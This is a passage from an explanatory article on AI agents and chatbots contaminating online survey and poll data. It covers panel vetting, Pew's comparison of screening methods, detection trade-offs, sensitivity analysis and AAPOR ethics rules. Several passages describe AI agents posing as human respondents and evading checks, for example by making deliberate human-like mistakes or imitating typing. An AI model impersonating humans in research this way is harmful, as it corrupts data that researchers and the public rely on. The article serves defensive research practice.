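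The gap between 1% of submissions and 9% of participants probably has more to do with the tasks. Asher and colleagues studied open-ended questions, where a chatbot saves the most effort, while Guntuku's team counted everything its workers did on Prolific. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to a third in text-heavy crowd work. A pollster whose questionnaire is nearly all tick boxes should expect a rate closer to Guntuku's than to Lin's.

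A detector's flags are also less reliable when AI writes a smaller share of the answers. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* advertises a detector for AI-written answers that wrongly flags 0.6% of genuine participants and is right in 98.7% of the cases it flags. Both figures can be true only if AI wrote about a third or more of the answers. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 answers, the detector would wrongly flag about 59 written by people, so even if it caught all 100 AI answers, only 63% of its flags would be correct.

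## What can pollsters and researchers do about it?

Westwood thinks researchers who depend on screening questions or on tracking respondents' behavior to catch AI will ultimately fail. Most of his recommendations are about controlling who gets into a survey, so that researchers have fewer AI answers to catch.

### Making panels explain themselves

He would first require panels to tell buyers how they police their members. The table lists the five practices he wants disclosed, what each could stop, and what it would miss.

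| What the panel would disclose | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How often it re-verifies members | someone using a bought account | a real member who uses an AI agent |
| How many surveys a member may take per day or week | one account earning money around the clock | an operator with many accounts |
| How many surveys each member took in the last 1, 7 and 30 days | people who take surveys for a living | surveys taken on other panels |
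| Each member's record on quality checks, and any reports of AI use | repeat offenders | an AI that passes the checks |
| Whether members are where they claim to live, and whether they hide their location | operators abroad | an operator with a home connection in the right state |

Westwood would treat a panel as high-risk if it can't or won't answer these five questions, but a panel could also lie. The executives accused of fabricating data at Op4G, for example, could have given reassuring answers to all five.

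Panels can answer questions about their practices at little cost, but the practices themselves can be expensive. A panel that sells 100,000 completed surveys a week needs 5,000 active members if each may take 20 a week, and 20,000 if each may take five. Verasight's *A Simple, but Crucial, Strategy for Keeping Bots and AI Fraud out* (2026) notes that new members are expensive to recruit, which tempts companies to send each member as many surveys as possible.

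A panel company's answers about verification may also apply to only some of the people in a sample. In *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research*, Dutwin (2026), the head of NORC's AmeriSpeak panel, says that companies often go outside their own panel to fill quotas for small groups, and that they seem to verify only the people in their core panel.

### Checking identity and locking the screen

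Identity checks make it much harder for one person to run fifty fake panel members. Westwood suggests adapting the technology that adult websites use to check ages or that Uber uses to check drivers' licenses. These checks wouldn't stop a verified member from having an AI agent answer the survey. People would also have to identify themselves before answering questions about topics such as drug use, and some would lie or leave.

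Pollsters could use software that takes over the respondent's screen, as some standardized tests do. It could keep a respondent from opening a chatbot in another window, but not from photographing the questions with a phone. Westwood thinks the idea probably isn't viable because so many people now take surveys on their phones, where locking the screen is impractical.

### Choosing the respondents

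When a survey draws its sample from home addresses or voter records, researchers choose whom to invite, so nobody can sign up an AI to take part. Westwood recommends recruiting this way when researchers need a high level of assurance. Some political pollsters already recruit this way. In Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud*, one says he realized in 2012 that he couldn't tell whether a sample was representative unless its members came from the voter file, a database of registered voters.

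Besides the cost, the drawback is that a voter file leaves out many people who aren't registered. A randomly chosen panel member can also still use a chatbot, so Dutwin, whose panel competes with the opt-in companies, goes too far in describing probability-based recruitment as "inoculated against fraud".

Face-to-face interviews stop nearly all AI answers because the interviewer can see who is talking. But they are slow and expensive, and people may be less candid with a stranger than in an online survey. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions as an alternative, though a researcher still has to spend time with each participant. Westwood also mentions student samples, which can be supervised but don't represent the public, and administrative records, which can show who voted but not why.

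### Pew's test of three screening methods

Most researchers will keep using volunteers, so they need to know how well screening works. Mercer's August 2026 study for Pew compared three screening methods on the same 11,114 opt-in respondents. CloudResearch supplied the respondents from Cint's marketplace, and they took the survey in the week of November 14, 2024.

The first method was the set of four trap questions, which covered the made-up social media platform, the trip to the Space Station, payments from a railroad agency that closed in 1920, and service on a rare type of icebreaker.

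The second was Sentry, a CloudResearch product that gives respondents a few questions before the survey and checks their device, browser and location. It normally turns away anyone who fails. For this study, CloudResearch let everyone through and recorded who had failed, so Mercer could compare the results with and without them. The most common reason for failing was a bad written answer.

For the third, Pew asked respondents for their name and address and looked for a match in a commercial voter file. Only 49% agreed to provide these details, and 73% of those who agreed were found in the file.

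Because Pew couldn't know which respondents were bogus, Mercer weighted each screened sample to match the US population and looked for three signs of bad data: answering yes to everything, irrelevant or nonsensical writing, and a tendency to choose whichever answer came first. For example, 43% of respondents said undocumented immigrants shouldn't be allowed to stay legally when that option was at the top, but only 34% did when it was at the bottom.

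| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| People needed to end up with 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,215 | 1,935 | 2,795 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
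| Reported 2024 presidential vote | tie | Harris +3 | Harris +6 | Harris +7 |

Trap questions and Sentry both helped, but neither removed all the bad data. Sentry turned away nearly half the sample and still left 5% with problematic written answers. The comparison also favors each method on the measure closest to what it checks. Trap questions, which catch people who say yes too often, nearly eliminated that habit, and Sentry, which includes a written question, did best on written answers.

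Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse, mainly because it excluded everyone who wanted privacy. Only 3% of people who declined to give their details said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The figure was still 12% after matching, so the voter file apparently did little to separate real people from bogus ones. Mercer suspects that some bogus respondents gave another person's details. These results aren't evidence against recruiting from a voter file, where the pollster picks the names.

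All three methods also moved the estimate of the presidential vote away from the real result, a narrow win for Trump. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, but bogus respondents had been hiding this by claiming to have voted for Trump. Those with problematic written answers favored him by 29 points. In an earlier Pew study that asked about 2020, respondents who said yes to almost everything claimed to have voted for Biden by similar or larger margins, so bogus respondents may just pick the winner. Because one error can offset another, a pollster can't judge a screening method by whether it brings one estimate closer to the truth.

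The study provides little evidence about AI agents because few were around in November 2024. A language model would easily avoid the trap questions, and an operator with a stolen identity could pass the voter file match.

### The cost of harder questions

Researchers might make their screening questions harder. As Westwood warned, this would also remove real people with less education or weaker English, which would bias the results if their opinions differ from everyone else's.

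Suppose 1,000 real people take a poll about raising the minimum wage. Of these, 400 have no education beyond high school and 600 have more. Failing a tricky reasoning question removes 160 people from the less educated group and 60 from the more educated group. In the less educated group, 75% of those who fail the question support the raise, compared with 55% of those who pass. In the more educated group, 45% support it whether they pass or fail.

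| | Support for the raise |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 52.2% |
| The 780 who passed | 48.1% |
| The 780 who passed, weighted by education | 49.0% |

The screening question has turned a majority into a minority. Weighting restores the less educated group's share of the sample but can't recover the opinions of people who failed the question, so it corrects less than a quarter of the error.

This kind of bias is hard to notice. In Pew's study, the trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 points more often than white ones. Mercer thinks many of those flagged were falsely claiming to be Hispanic. A difficult reading question could produce the same pattern by removing real Hispanic people who are less comfortable in English. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to try the question on people they know are real members of the group. Zhang and colleagues tested people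 in person for the same reason, but 211 people are too few to give reliable error rates for small groups.

### Looking for human limits

Some proposed tests use tasks that AI does badly. Rilla and colleagues suggest altered optical illusions, which current models often get wrong, but they expect this weakness to fade as models improve.

Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities*, propose building tests around the limits of human reasoning instead. This helps because people's limits change much more slowly than AI's. A respondent who fails a hard probability problem would look human, so the test wouldn't penalize people with little schooling.

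Treating perfect scores as a sign of AI could penalize real people, most of them probably good at math. If 1% of people can solve every problem in a set, this method would wrongly flag ten people in a sample of 1,000. That matters little in a national poll, but it could seriously distort a survey of engineers, who are more likely to get perfect scores. An operator can also tell the AI to make mistakes, though it would have to make the kinds of mistakes people typically make.

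### Several defenses at once

Every test has gaps, so Rilla and colleagues recommend combining them. Researchers can block pasting, put instructions in pictures or videos, record typing, and hide instructions that only software will read. Platforms can forbid unauthorized AI use and give refunds for contaminated data. Asking people not to use AI also helps somewhat, but in one experiment the team cites, up to 24% of crowd workers used it anyway.

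Combining tests catches more AIs but also wrongly flags more people. Suppose three tests each miss 30% of AIs and wrongly flag 2% of people. If their errors are independent, only 2.7% of AIs will pass all three, but 5.9% of people will fail at least one. The errors probably aren't independent, because a builder who makes an agent good at imitating human typing may also have prepared it for the other tests.

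Rilla and colleagues warn that visible AI checks can also make people suspicious and change how they behave. In a game, for example, participants may start to wonder whether their partner is a bot. People who keep failing checks unfairly may also stop trying.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends planning for the AI answers that get through. It suggests matching the source of the data to its role as evidence, so a researcher might use a cheap opt-in sample to try out an idea and a better-protected one to confirm it. It also calls for a minimum reporting checklist and for sensitivity analyses, which estimate how much a result would change if some respondents were AIs. If a share p of the sample is AI, then

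human effect = (measured effect − p × AI effect) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose an experiment finds an effect of 5 points, and AI respondents would show a 33.7-point effect, as in Westwood's experiment on military strikes. If AIs made up 5% of the sample, the effect among people would still be about 3.5 points. If they made up 15%, it would disappear. Researchers rarely know the AI effect, but they can try several values and report what share of AIs in the sample would account for the whole finding. This takes almost no work and doesn't exclude any respondents.

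### What the companies promise

Panel companies have responded to Westwood's study with promises of their own. The companies have a commercial interest in these promises, and Dutwin wrote in February 2026 that they hadn't backed them up with full transparency or rigorous research.

Verasight says it has always limited how many surveys its members can take, and never sends them straight from one survey to the next. It advises buyers to ask every supplier for its weekly maximum, but doesn't give its own in the same article. It also says two independent studies found almost no sign of AI agents in its surveys. But its respondents failed Zhang's tests significantly more often than the people tested in person.

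Prolific's guarantee to pay back double for AI responses gives the company a reason to keep agents out, but also a reason not to find the ones that get in. If 40 agents get into a sample of 1,000 and nobody detects them, the customer gets nothing. If the customer does detect them and each response cost $2, Prolific pays back $160, but that doesn't correct a study that has already been published.

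Pollster Gary Langer has questioned several companies about their methods. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), Langer (2026) recalls a Prolific sales representative saying that the company's detection identifies 100% of bots and 99% of language models. Another supplier said it recruited "by invitation", which turned out to include a banner ad on social media. Langer had asked suppliers for evidence that their controls work and was still waiting for it.

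Even good controls don't help if pollsters don't turn them on. Langer cites a news report that YouGov blamed human error for not activating some quality controls in the churchgoing survey. The Bible Society, which had paid for the survey, said it couldn't see YouGov's detection systems and had to rely on the company's assurances.

Langer therefore advises researchers to host the questionnaire themselves and set their own rules for rejecting and replacing respondents. Westwood prefers panels that run the whole survey. A researcher who hosts the survey can add tests and inspect the raw data, but the panel can no longer see what its members do there. Sharing data on suspicious respondents with the panel would give it back some of that information.

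Westwood also hopes the market will shrink to fewer, carefully vetted panels. That would require buyers to know which panels are carefully vetted.

### Professional standards

In June 2026, AAPOR members approved a revised ethics code, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*. It defines respondents as human beings and says researchers shouldn't use words like "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. It also requires anyone who mixes AI-generated answers with human ones to make that clear.

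When pollsters publish a result, the code also requires them to disclose how they protected the quality of their data, including any screening for bots or fabricated profiles. Pollsters who did nothing must say so. AAPOR's *Call for Comments* (2026), which introduced the draft, explained that readers shouldn't have to infer what is missing.

Some of Westwood's five questions overlap with the code. A pollster must describe how the panel recruits and keeps its members within 30 days of a request, including the average number of invitations they get each month. But an average may not reveal that a few members take surveys all day. The code also doesn't require pollsters to report how often their checks miss AI or wrongly exclude people.

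Other guidance mainly covers researchers' own use of AI. AAPOR's *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026) offers a framework for disclosing that use, and AAPOR has set up a subcommittee to extend the guidance.

AAPOR expects all pollsters to follow its code, but a fraudster can ignore it. In August, AAPOR (2026) condemned an organization that had admitted inventing polls. By then, at least one news outlet and some polling websites had shared them. Membership doesn't guarantee quality either, because AAPOR doesn't certify anyone's competence.

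### What a reader can check

A reader can start by checking how the pollster found its respondents. "An online survey of 1,500 adults" could describe people chosen at random from a list of addresses or people who clicked on an ad. Terms like "probability-based" and "address-based" point to random selection, while "opt-in" and "nonprobability" mean volunteers. A margin of error doesn't show whether respondents were randomly selected, because many pollsters report one for volunteers too. AAPOR allows this only if they explain the model behind it.

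The company named on a poll may not have supplied the respondents, so the supplier is the next thing to check. The pollster should name the supplier in the methods statement and say whether the sample came from one panel or several sources. If the sample came from a marketplace, the pollster may not know how the original panels checked their members.

The statement should also include how many respondents the pollster removed and why. A sales representative told Langer that quality checks typically remove 3% of respondents, while Langer's own firm has removed 15% or more elsewhere. Without the reasons, readers can't tell whether the lower figure reflects a cleaner panel or weaker checks. If the only checks were attention questions and a minimum completion time, the pollster has done very little to keep out AI.

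Results for small groups deserve the most suspicion, and the published tables alone sometimes reveal a problem. Langer describes an opt-in survey by the Orthodox Studies Institute in which more than a quarter of those who identified as Macedonian Orthodox were Black or Hispanic, and the institute didn't believe its own results.
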